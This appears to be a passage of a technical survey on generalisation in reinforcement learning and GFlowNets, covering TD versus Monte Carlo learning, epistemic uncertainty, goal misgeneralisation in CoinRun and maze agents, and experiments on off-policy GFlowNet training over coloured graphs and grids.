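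With $\gamma = 0.99$, TD learning diverged when updates spread widely around the ring. When updates hardly spread, it fitted the training states but left the values of the other ten at zero. Monte Carlo learning remained stable with wide updates and had a lower error on the untrained states, although it blurred the sudden change in value at the reward. A network that bootstraps may therefore have to give up some generalisation to learn at all.

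*Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also associates interference with drops in performance during training. It measures interference as the change in squared TD error after updates, which takes less computation than comparing gradients and avoids the first-order approximation. Methods that lowered this measure reduced harmful interference more effectively than training networks to align their gradients. Trying to improve generalisation by raising interference everywhere could therefore make learning worse.

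Bootstrapping also has advantages over measured returns. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains a model to estimate, at each moment, how likely a robot is to complete its task. The TD and Monte Carlo targets have the same expected value here, but the Monte Carlo targets vary more. On LIBERO, the robot benchmark described earlier, the TD version tracked task progress substantially better. Theory does not yet settle when this advantage should outweigh the costs. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) notes that an earlier work listed the efficiency of bootstrapping as one of four major open problems. Its error bounds, which depend on how many actual rewards each target uses, offer some insight into the question.

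TD learning did slightly better in a direct comparison on new combinations of familiar situations. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, 2025) trained agents to carry boxes around a grid. In one setting, the agent practised moving boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent quarter, and was tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. In another, some boxes were already on their targets during training, but the agent had to move all of them at test time.

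TD learning can link the end of one experience to the start of another, which should help in such tests, and it did generalise slightly better than Monte Carlo learning. But Monte Carlo agents also solved new combinations, and in the second setting their generalisation gap was often about as small. The size of the value network mattered much more than the choice of method, and larger networks narrowed the generalisation gap for both. In the first setting, performance fell rapidly as the number of boxes grew, and even TD agents could fail when a route passed through arrangements that never occurred in training.

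## Why can an agent that does well in training do the wrong thing elsewhere?

Better features and more stable targets help a network apply what it has learned to new levels. But a few training levels leave much about new levels unknown, and the policy that earns the most reward in training takes no precautions against mistakes. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that this makes generalisation in RL a different problem from generalisation in supervised learning.

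Their example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the right one. The robot can learn all the maps of the training zoos, so reading the map is the best policy there. But if it reads fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, it would do better in new zoos to look through the windows, although that was the worse policy in every training zoo. Formally, nothing is hidden from the robot, because the map contains all the necessary information, but in practice the otters' location is hidden if the robot cannot read the map reliably.

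### A guessing game

To test the argument, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a game. In each episode the agent sees one picture of a piece of clothing and guesses which of ten classes it belongs to. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again about the same picture. The episode ends after a correct guess, which gives a reward of 0, or after 20 guesses.

In one experiment, a DQN agent trained on 10,000 pictures, guessing the class of each. The trained agent always names the class with the highest estimated value, and the picture does not change after a wrong guess, so the agent repeats the same wrong answer until time runs out. Two variants matched its training performance but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other went through a classifier's list of classes from most to least likely.

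Suppose that, given the training data, a new picture has a 90 per cent chance of being a shirt and a 10 per cent chance of being a coat. These are the expected numbers of wrong guesses:

| Policy | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Shirt first, then coat | 0.1 |
| Shirt with probability 3/4 and coat with probability 1/4, every time | 0.6 |
| A coin toss every time | 1.0 |
| Always shirt | 2.0 |

The agent that always answers "shirt" is right about nine pictures in ten, but it makes twice as many wrong guesses as one that guesses by coin toss, because it loses 20 points on each picture it fails. With one guess per picture, as in ordinary classification, it would tie for best of the four with the policy that tries "shirt" first.

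The first policy needs a memory of earlier guesses. Without memory, an agent that guesses class $y$ with probability $\pi_y$, when the class has probability $p_y$, makes on average

$$\sum_y p_y\,\frac{1-\pi_y}{\pi_y}$$

wrong guesses if there is no time limit. Setting the derivatives equal under the constraint $\sum_y \pi_y = 1$ gives $\pi_y \propto \sqrt{p_y}$, which here is a ratio of 3 to 1. The best policy without memory is therefore random, even though every picture has exactly one correct label.

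### Many environments that fit the same training data

The same reasoning applies to any environment the agent has seen only in part. Many possible environments $M$ agree with the training data $D$ but differ elsewhere. If the real environment comes from the assumed prior distribution, the expected return of a policy at test time is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

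This is also the return in a game where $M$ is drawn at random at the start of each episode and the agent cannot see it. Ghosh and colleagues call this game an epistemic POMDP (partially observed Markov decision process), where "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge.

A policy can be optimal in almost all possible environments and still be a bad choice. Suppose pressing a button earns 1 point in 99 per cent of them and loses 199 points in the rest, while waiting earns nothing. Always pressing is optimal with probability 0.99, but it loses 1 point per step on average. Pressing at random half the time loses only half a point per step. The penalty can be made as large as we like, so a policy that is best in training can be arbitrarily bad in new environments. The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often.

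The agent should be random only where it is uncertain, so adding the same amount of randomness everywhere does not solve the problem. Suppose the goal lies at either the far left or the far right of a tree with ten successive forks. The best policy without memory picks a side at random and keeps to it, so it succeeds on half its attempts. If the agent also takes a wrong turn 10 per cent of the time at each later fork, it succeeds on only 19 per cent.

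Hidden uncertainty may help explain why random actions narrowed the gap in CoinRun more than weight decay did, and why Keshari's agents did far better in Miner when they sampled their actions.

Nobody can compute $P(M \mid D)$ for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with LEEP. LEEP trains four policies with PPO, each on its own random resample of the training levels, and penalises each policy for differing from a combined policy. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns, then rescales these values to sum to 1. If three policies go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9, the combined policy chooses each direction half the time. A plain average would go left 70 per cent of the time.

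After training on 200 levels, LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels of three Procgen games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and about the same on BigFish. Its generalisation gap was smaller than PPO's in all four. With only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's test score fell during training and ended below that of the untrained network. This did not happen with LEEP. Four policies trained without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, and averaging the policies also worked less well than LEEP, so the improvement did not come only from having several networks. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four resamples are a crude substitute for all the environments that fit the data. The policies also have no memory, so they can act randomly when uncertain but cannot rule out what they have already tried.

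### When similar environments do not help

An agent could reduce its uncertainty by training in more environments. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) shows that how easy this is depends on the way in which the environments are similar.

Suppose an episode has $H$ steps and a total reward between 0 and 1. If two environments differ by at most $\xi_r$ in the reward for any action and by at most $\xi_{tr}$ in the probabilities of what follows, a classical result bounds the difference in any policy's value:

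$$|V_1(\pi) - V_2(\pi)| \le H\,(\xi_r + \xi_{tr}).$$

When both differences are much smaller than $1/H$, a policy that solves one environment nearly solves them all. This guarantee is no longer useful when the differences are about $1/H$. Malik and colleagues construct a family of environments that share states, actions and transitions but have rewards that differ by about $1/H$. Each is easy to solve alone, and a single policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them. Yet finding a policy that does well on average can take on the order of $\min(A^H, 2^d)$ queries, where $A$ is the number of actions and $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and at least 50 features, this is about $10^{15}$ queries.

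Solving environments separately can mislead an agent. Suppose that going left at the first step can lead to full reward in every environment, but the later actions needed are different in each one. Going right can also lead to full reward, and the same later actions work in every environment. An agent that solves the environments one at a time finds left and right equally good, although only right is part of a policy that generalises.

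Requiring one policy to be near-optimal from every state, including those it would never visit, rules out this case. If the environments also share deterministic transitions, Malik and colleagues prove that an agent can build a good policy step by step, averaging each action's estimated value over sampled environments. For two actions, 50 steps, an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives about 2 million samples per step. This is still a large number, but it grows only polynomially with episode length. They call this a toy setting. Their negative result shows that similar rewards and transitions are not enough to make generalisation easy. It is a worst case, so it does not show that Procgen or peptide design is this hard.

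### Hidden context has to be in memory

In the guessing game, memory helped the agent to rule out wrong answers. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that memory is sometimes necessary. Suppose an agent isn't told which of two versions of an environment it is in. The versions require different actions in the same state, and every near-optimal policy is likely to reach that state in both. When a near-optimal agent reaches it, the distribution of its memory contents must differ between the versions. Otherwise its actions would have the same distribution in both, and it would often choose wrongly in at least one.

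The ForkWorld experiment used a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent knows whether its target is up or down, but in half the episodes the "up" and "down" buttons are swapped. Always choosing one direction at the fork succeeds half the time. A DQN agent without memory succeeded in only 19 per cent of episodes, because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. An agent that saw its last few states and actions succeeded in 88 per cent, and two agents with recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step, succeeded in 75 and 78 per cent. A memoryless agent that was told whether the buttons were swapped always succeeded. A recurrent agent given the same information reached 78 per cent, so the recurrent agents' shortfall may have more to do with training than with working out whether the buttons were swapped.

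Yamin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the hidden version from each network's internal activity. On the first visit to the fork, the classifier did no better than chance, since nothing in the corridor reveals how the buttons work. After the agent had tried a direction and returned, accuracy rose to at least 97 per cent for the agents with memory and stayed at 50 per cent for the agent without memory.

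### The coin and the end of the level

An agent may competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations because that goal matched the intended one only in training. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it. The agent still acts skilfully, whereas an agent that is uncertain what to do often gets stuck or wanders. "Goal" here describes behaviour, meaning that the agent acts as if it were maximising a different reward. This can happen even when the reward function is entirely correct.

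In one experiment, PPO agents trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. This was far more levels than an agent needs to play new ones well. When the coin was moved to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward on every training level, so more levels of the same kind could not have distinguished the two goals.

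The agents missed the coin much less often when its position was random in just 2 per cent of training levels, and less often still when that share was larger. The variety that matters here is therefore in where the coin sits relative to the end of the level, which was the same in all 100,000 original layouts.

An agent can rely on a shortcut even when the shortcut doesn't work perfectly in training. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, agents learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

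In another experiment, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every extra key led to an extra reward. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because keys come up more often than rewards.

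PPO's policy and critic also learned different substitutes for the coin. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Correcting the critic would therefore not necessarily correct the policy.

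### Which features win

If several goals fit the training data equally well, the network's biases determine which one it learns. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, which means they relied more on colour than on shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a much larger scale. They used PPO to train convolutional networks in random 8 by 8 mazes. Each goal was an object with one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Twelve agents trained on one goal each for 3 million steps. Copies of them then trained on a second goal for another 3 million steps, which gave 96 more agents. A further 190 agents trained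 with a second, unrewarded object present in at least one stage.

For the tests, Brown and Young added green and two new shapes, making 24 objects in total. Each agent played 100 mazes with each of the 276 possible pairs. Training did not require agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs.

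Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. Which feature an agent preferred also depended on the pair it was trained on. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. A general rule such as "networks prefer shape" would therefore be wrong for some agents.

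Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger, and the preference for the new feature developed only weakly. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

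Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model. The value $v$ of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on a goal $g$ raises its value to a fixed level $v^*$ and changes the value of any other object or feature $x$ according to its similarity to $g$:

$$v_{\text{new}}(x) = v_{\text{old}}(x) + \big(v^* - v_{\text{old}}(g)\big)\,\frac{K(x,g)}{K(g,g)}.$$

The similarities $K$ come from fitting the model to the agents' choices. With their fitted similarities, all values starting at zero and $v^* = 1$, the formula gives:

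| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of $0.56 - 0.14 = 0.42$. The second stage adds only the remaining 0.58, part of which goes to red, so the cross ends at 0.25 instead of 0.67. The second stage barely reduces the diamond's value.

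The model, with 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, predicted the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. The figure was 79.0 per cent when Brown and Young disregarded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. They calculated these percentages on the same agents they used to fit the model, but its average error was almost as low on agents left out of the fitting. A version that used only the last training stage was right in 77.3 per cent of pairs, and one that ignored the order of the stages was right in 87.1 per cent, so order had large effects in some cases but little effect overall.

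The study covers one network design, one algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. The preference for shape may be specific to convolutional networks. The plasticity problems described in the previous section could also explain why earlier goals persisted.

### Two reward hypotheses and a mentor

Adding levels with a moved coin works if the designer already knows that the coin's position matters. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for finding ambiguity in what the agent is rewarded for. The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then recorded its first 50 steps in each of 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without rewards. An algorithm compared these images with the training data and produced two reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level.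 A person looked at one image for each function and picked the correct one. The agent then trained on the new kind of level for 100,000 steps, using the chosen function as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy of moving right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Two hypotheses, maximising their average | 65.4% |
| Two hypotheses, one chosen by a person | 71.7% |

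Even a fixed policy that ignores the coin often runs into it, so the standard agent's 59.1 per cent is weak evidence that it was looking for the coin. With the algorithm and one human choice, the improvement over the fixed policy rose from 3.6 to 16.2 percentage points, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Armstrong and colleagues tested the algorithm on only one game. It is proprietary, and several of them worked for the company that owns it. The agent also trained on the new kind of level, without true rewards, so its score does not measure zero-shot generalisation.

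Another remedy is to let the agent ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) paired a standard CoinRun agent with a second agent trained on randomly placed coins. The standard agent handed over control for a step whenever its action probabilities suggested it was uncertain. This raised its score, but it rarely asked for help when the misplaced coin came into view. It mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the far right wall.

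Asking at random times worked significantly better. A detector of unusual images, applied either to the screen or to the agent's internal features, did only about as well as random asking. To find out how much improvement was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than the other methods. The controller given the screen asked for help 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller given only the standard agent's internal features asked less often with a coin present (6.1 per cent) than without one (13.4 per cent), and mostly asked near ledges.

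The agent's features probably do not represent the coin, because it never needed to tell the coin from the end of the level. This fits Langosco and colleagues' experiment, in which the critic's value estimates did not depend on the coin. It also suggests a limit to methods like LEEP. If the coin is at the end of every training level, it is there in every resample too, so all four policies could agree confidently on the wrong goal.

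### What correct extrapolation requires

A training score measures how well a policy does where the possible goals call for the same behaviour, so choosing between those goals requires other information. In one experiment this came from the 2 per cent of levels where the coin was placed randomly, and in another from a person choosing between two images. Without such information, the outcome depends on the network's biases, which favoured colour in one set of mazes and shape in another. For the agent trained on a yellow line, neither the yellow gem nor the red line is the correct choice until someone specifies what the line was for.

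The network also has to retain the features that distinguish the goals. An agent whose features omit the coin cannot become uncertain about it, and anyone correcting that agent's goal would also have to teach it to recognise the coin. If the right choice remains unknown, the agent needs a policy that does acceptably in each of the possible environments, which may require memory or acting randomly at the right points.

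Average scores can hide these failures even when the test includes cases that expose them. The standard agent in the table reached the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels with a randomly placed coin. If such levels made up 2 per cent of a test, the agent's failures on them would lower its overall success rate by only 0.8 points. Testers would have to report those levels separately to notice the problem.

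## Do models that build combinatorial objects give the right probability to objects they never saw?

Errors are harder to detect in a GFlowNet than in an RL agent, whose score usually drops when it fails on a new level. The correct probability of one molecule depends on the rewards of all the others, and nobody can add those up for a space of $10^{16}$ molecules. Atanackovic and Bengio therefore tested the generalisation hypothesis in a space small enough to list completely.

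### 72,296 coloured graphs

Their environment contains every graph of up to seven nodes in which each node has one of two colours, 72,296 graphs in all. The model builds a graph piece by piece and may stop at any point, so every state can be a finished object. A short program computes the exact probability that a trained model produces each graph. It starts with probability 1 at the initial state and splits each graph's visit probability among the graphs the model could build next. The probability of producing a graph is its visit probability times the chance of stopping there. The calculation takes about ten seconds on a graphics processor. A similar calculation in the other direction, from the rewards back to the initial state, gives the true flows.

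Atanackovic and Bengio defined three rewards of increasing difficulty. Their logarithms lie between −10 and 0, so the best graph can be about 22,000 times as probable as the worst. In the counting task, the reward depends only on the numbers $r$ and $g$ of red and green nodes:

$$\log R = -2.5\,\Big|\,r + \frac{g}{2} - 3\,\Big|.$$

Any graph of three red nodes gets the maximum reward, and any graph of seven red nodes gets the minimum. In the neighbours task, the reward depends on how many nodes have an even number of neighbours of the opposite colour. In the cliques task, which is the hardest, the reward depends on sets of four nodes that are all joined to one another, with at least three in the same colour. When ordinary graph networks were trained to predict the three rewards, their errors on held-out graphs rose with the expected difficulty of the task.

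A fourth reward, equal for every graph, was only a little easier for a GFlowNet than the other three. Even with equal rewards, the model has to send more flow towards choices that lead to more graphs, so it must learn how many graphs each choice leads to. A network that only predicts rewards doesn't need to learn these counts.

To build the test set, Atanackovic and Bengio repeatedly picked a random graph with at least six nodes and hid it along with all its descendants, the graphs that the model could build from it. About 35 picks were enough to hide a tenth of the space. The hidden graphs are new states in the terms of the earlier table. Hiding single graphs at random would have left close relatives of most of them in the training set. This method instead removes whole substructures from training, which they compare to drug discovery, where most large fragments of molecules never come up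 during a training run.

They compared the learned and true distributions in two ways. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and depends mostly on graphs with high probability. The mean absolute error of the log-probability counts every graph equally, and a value of 0.69 means a typical probability is wrong by a factor of two. Which task was harder sometimes depended on the measure.

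### Learning the true flows directly

In their first experiment, Atanackovic and Bengio trained networks by ordinary regression instead of GFlowNet training, which was possible because the true flows are available in this environment. They fixed a uniform backward policy so that only one set of flows was correct, and trained the networks on 90 per cent of the graphs. Some networks learned the flow along each step and others learned the forward probabilities.

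Both kinds of network recovered the intended distribution fairly well, including on the hidden graphs. Networks that learned the forward probabilities came closer to it than a GFlowNet trained normally, except when measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence on the cliques task, even though the GFlowNet could visit every graph. Part of an ordinary GFlowNet's error therefore comes from the training procedure, not from the difficulty of representing the flows. Regression also worked on short strings of zeros and ones and on a two-dimensional grid, including a version of the grid with 40 per cent of the states hidden.

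Changing the rewards so that more graphs had high ones made little difference on the graph tasks. On this evidence, generalisation depends more on how hard the reward is to work out from the object than on how the reward values are distributed. Atanackovic and Bengio add that a sparser reward would still make exploration harder.

The regression targets contain information about the hidden graphs, because a flow adds up the rewards of everything downstream. Suppose BB is the hidden string in the earlier example with four strings. The true flow through B is still 6, and the visible string BA accounts for 2 of it, so the remaining 4 must be BB's reward. Atanackovic and Bengio accepted this leak because they wanted to find out how learnable the flows are, but nobody has such targets in a real application. The experiment shows that correct flows follow patterns a network can extend, but not whether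 a GFlowNet would find those flows without access to the hidden rewards.

### Shuffled rewards

The second experiment adapts the random-label test described earlier. If a network fits the true targets much faster than shuffled ones, the true targets have structure that it can use. Atanackovic and Bengio call this difference a memorisation gap. A GFlowNet's targets can get structure from the match between graphs and rewards, and from the way construction steps connect the graphs. Shuffling the rewards among the graphs and then recalculating the flows destroys the first source of structure but keeps the second.

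| Target | Rewards match graphs | Construction structure in the target | How the training loss fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | Yes | No | Without a plateau |
| Shuffled reward | No | No | Flat at first, then suddenly |
| True forward policy | Yes | Yes | Without a plateau |
| Forward policy for shuffled rewards | No | Yes | Slowly at first, then faster |
| Random policy | No | No | Flat at first, then suddenly |

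The forward policy for shuffled rewards was harder to fit than the true one but easier than the random one, so both sources of structure help the network.

Some structure remains after the shuffle because differences between individual rewards tend to average out when many are added together. Suppose a partial object leads to 272 finished ones, the average number of descendants of the graphs picked for the test set. Suppose also that their rewards are independent, have a standard deviation equal to their mean, and each count in full towards the flow. The flow then typically differs from its expected value by only $1/\sqrt{272}$, or about 6 per cent, so a network can predict it reasonably well from the number of descendants, without information about individual rewards. In the real tasks the averaging is weaker, because a few graphs have far higher rewards than the rest.

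The same argument limits what we can conclude from the gap. A network that has learned to count descendants can choose sensibly between large regions of the space, but it still cannot predict the shuffled reward of a particular hidden graph. The test also measures only how fast networks fit their training data, so it supports an explanation of why GFlowNets might generalise but does not measure whether they do.

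Image classifiers and agents in mazes can also memorise arbitrary targets, but they fit structured ones first. Atanackovic and Bengio found similar gaps in how fast networks fitted true and shuffled rewards on strings and on most grid tasks. On one grid task, networks fitted both equally fast, probably because the task was too easy for a gap to appear.

### Right rewards, wrong probabilities

The last of the three experiments returned to GFlowNet training and varied the source of the data. On-policy training uses objects that the current model just produced. Off-policy training uses objects from any other source, and is also called offline when they come from a fixed dataset. GFlowNet losses apply to any construction sequence, so researchers had counted offline training among the method's strengths. *Evaluating Generalization in GFlowNets for Molecule Design* (Nica, Jain and colleagues, 2022),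 for example, lists it as an advantage.

Atanackovic and Bengio sampled finished graphs from the dataset in five ways: uniformly, in proportion to reward, in proportion to the model's current probability, or in proportion to either of two measures of the model's error. They then removed parts of each graph at random and reversed the order of removal to get a construction sequence. They trained the model with subtrajectory balance, a loss that compares flows over every stretch of the sequence and so lies between detailed balance and trajectory balance.

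On the graph tasks with a tenth of the graphs hidden, the learned distribution had trouble converging for all five choices. Even with nothing hidden, some choices failed badly on the neighbours and cliques tasks. Yet the models had learned the rewards. A GFlowNet implies a reward for each graph, namely its flow times the probability of stopping there:

$$\log \hat R(s) = \log F(s) + \log P_F(\text{stop} \mid s).$$

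This implied reward was reasonable throughout, even on hidden graphs.

A small example shows how both can be true. From the starting state, a model can stop, move to a visible object, or move to a hidden object, each for a reward of 1. Each object can be built in only one order.

| | True values | Possible result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| Flow through the start | 3 | 10 |
| Probability of stopping | 1/3 | 0.1 |
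| Probability of the visible object | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the hidden object | 1/3 | 0.8 |
| Flow times probability of stopping | 1 | 1 |

The loss on all visible sequences is zero in both columns, because $10 \times 0.1$ is also 1. The network may also correctly estimate the flow at the hidden object as 1, by analogy with the visible one. The start then sends 8 units towards an object whose own flow is 1, but no training sequence includes that step. A model trained on-policy would take that step 80 per cent of the time and incur a detailed balance loss of $(\ln 8)^2 \approx 4.3$ each time.

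Small errors may have a similar effect when nothing is hidden. Computing a graph's probability involves multiplying the probabilities of all the choices on the way to it, while the implied reward uses only the network's outputs at the graph itself. If the logarithm of each forward probability is 0.1 too high over 20 steps, the product is too high by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7. On-policy training concentrates on the routes that the model overuses, which off-policy training may rarely sample.

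The correct answer minimises the loss whether or not graphs are hidden. Fawkes and Hartford, in *$f$-Trajectory Balance*, describe the established result that squared errors in log-probability have the same global minimum on-policy and off-policy, and they extend it to a wider family of losses. The failure when no graphs are hidden must therefore come from how training approaches that minimum. When graphs are hidden, the loss on the visible data has many minima, most of them wrong.

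Another version of the experiment mixed the model's own choices with those of a policy trained to visit all graphs equally often. On the neighbours and cliques tasks, even a small share of the other policy's choices could make the learned distribution worse, yet the implied reward was most accurate when all the choices came from that policy. Small shares barely affected the counting task. On grids and strings, models trained offline learned the distribution adequately even with a tenth of the states hidden. Atanackovic and Bengio suggest that these environments are simpler. The failures on graphs may therefore not carry over to peptides, which are strings.

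In their 2024 preprint, Atanackovic and Bengio present the sensitivity to off-policy data as support for their initial hypothesis that on-policy training is ideal. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they report the same main findings but call this sensitivity surprising and somewhat at odds with existing knowledge. They also acknowledge in the preprint that the on-policy models could visit every graph, so the experiments did not test how well on-policy training generalises to hidden graphs. Most results come from only three random seeds.

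### A good ranking with the wrong total

Drug designers may not need exact probabilities if the model ranks unseen objects correctly. Atanackovic and Bengio compared offline-trained GFlowNets to a supervised reward predictor. Training such a predictor is the standard first step when only a dataset is available. The first three rows of the table give the rank correlation with the true rewards over all hidden graphs, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The last three give the average rank of the best hidden graphs, counting from zero.

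| Measure and task | Supervised | Regression to true policy | Offline, trajectory balance | Offline, flow matching | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, cliques | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Correlation, neighbours | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Correlation, counting | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Rank of best, cliques | 21.5 | 13.3 | 18.1 | 17.7 | 7 |
| Rank of best, neighbours | 23.5 | 23.5 | 43.4 | 40.7 | 23.5 |
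| Rank of best, counting | 3.0 | 3.0 | 62.7 | 25.6 | 3 |

Flow matching is the original GFlowNet loss, from 2021. The offline GFlowNets ranked unseen graphs almost as well as the supervised network. A perfect average rank for the best graphs would be 3, and an average of 62.7 still puts them in the top 1 per cent of about 7,200. On the cliques task, the offline models ranked the best graphs slightly higher than the supervised network did, but the results varied too much over four runs for this difference to be reliable.

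Among the 100 best hidden graphs, the correlation for counting was only 0.44 for the supervised network and 0.24 for the offline GFlowNet trained with trajectory balance. Ties limit how high this correlation can be. If 7 graphs tie for first place and the other 93 tie for second, a model that separates the two groups perfectly but orders the graphs within each group arbitrarily scores 0.44. The supervised network therefore reached this maximum, and the GFlowNet fell 0.20 short of it.

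Atanackovic and Bengio compare the offline models' small deficit to the difficulty of learning values by TD in RL. But bootstrapping can't fully explain the deficit, because models trained with trajectory balance, which uses actual rewards, had it too.

A model can rank the hidden graphs correctly and still give them the wrong total probability. The offline models gave them too much and left little for the training graphs. As the training set grew, the best hidden graphs received an even larger share, although their true share depends only on their rewards. In CoinRun, by contrast, adding training levels brought test performance closer to training performance. Each added level constrains the same policy that the agent uses on new levels. In offline GFlowNet training, an added graph fixes the product of $Z$ and that graph's probability, but $Z$ can still grow, as it could in the four-string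 example while BB was unseen.

This error can be useful to a chemist who wants new high-scoring molecules, because the excess probability goes mostly to graphs with high rewards. It is serious if the probabilities themselves matter, for example when a GFlowNet estimates the probability of each of several scientific hypotheses.

### When a model's own samples are not enough

On-policy training corrects errors only in states the model visits. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) illustrates this limit with a chain of 100 states. At each state, the model either stops or moves to the next one. The first and last states have a reward of 101 and the other 98 have a reward of 1, so a correct model stops at each end with probability $101/300$, or about 34 per cent.

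If the model is initially equally likely to stop or move on, it reaches the last state with probability $2^{-99}$, about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. A model that never gets there can fit the other 99 states perfectly, and will then stop at the first state with probability $101/199$, or about 51 per cent. The example uses a table, so no generalisation is possible, but a network would also have little basis for predicting a high reward at the end after a long run of low ones.

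The proposed remedy is to train a second GFlowNet to seek out regions where the first has a high loss. The first model then learns partly from the second one's off-policy samples. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid What You Know*, also train a second GFlowNet, but direct it towards high-reward states in regions that the first one explores too little. They report that this makes the learned distribution significantly more accurate than earlier exploration methods did, which tended to sample regions the model already handled well.

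Off-policy data can therefore improve the distribution or ruin it. In the graph experiments, the data replaced the model's own samples or diluted them with samples chosen without regard to the model's errors. The newer methods add samples from regions that the model samples too little. However, two of the offline methods of choosing data in the graph experiments favoured graphs with large errors and still had trouble when graphs were left out of the dataset, so targeting errors is not enough if the largest ones lie outside the dataset.

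Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* that many flows can fit the same training data, and that the choice between them affects generalisation. In the earlier example of the mixed pair of letters, any split of the flow between A and B gives the same final probabilities, but a network that has assigned all the credit to B may favour B when it builds unfamiliar objects. Shen and colleagues changed how training assigns credit and also replayed high-reward objects more often, which is another use of off-policy data. Together these changes substantially improved sample efficiency on biochemical design tasks.

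### Hiding three quarters of a grid

A molecule generator sees only a tiny fraction of its space, so a test that hides a tenth of the space hides relatively little. *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (Krichel, Malkin and colleagues, 2024) hid about three quarters. The model starts in one corner of a square grid, and each move either raises one of the two coordinates by 1 or ends the episode. Nine regions have a reward slightly above 1, and the other cells have a reward of 0.001.

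The experiments used five grids with randomly chosen cells hidden, from 48 of 64 on the smallest to 675 of 900 on the largest. Models were trained with either trajectory balance or detailed balance, their learned distributions were calculated exactly, and the results were averaged over seven seeds. Detailed balance reconstructed the hidden part of the reward slightly better than trajectory balance did.

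Krichel and colleagues give two different descriptions of how cells were hidden. In the main text, they write that training ignored every sequence containing a hidden cell, but in a figure caption they write only that the model could not stop in one. With two possible moves at each step and one cell in four visible, the expected number of fully visible paths halves with each step, so under the first rule almost nothing beyond the starting corner would be left to learn from. The caption is therefore probably correct, in which case the model could pass through hidden cells during training and had to guess only their rewards.

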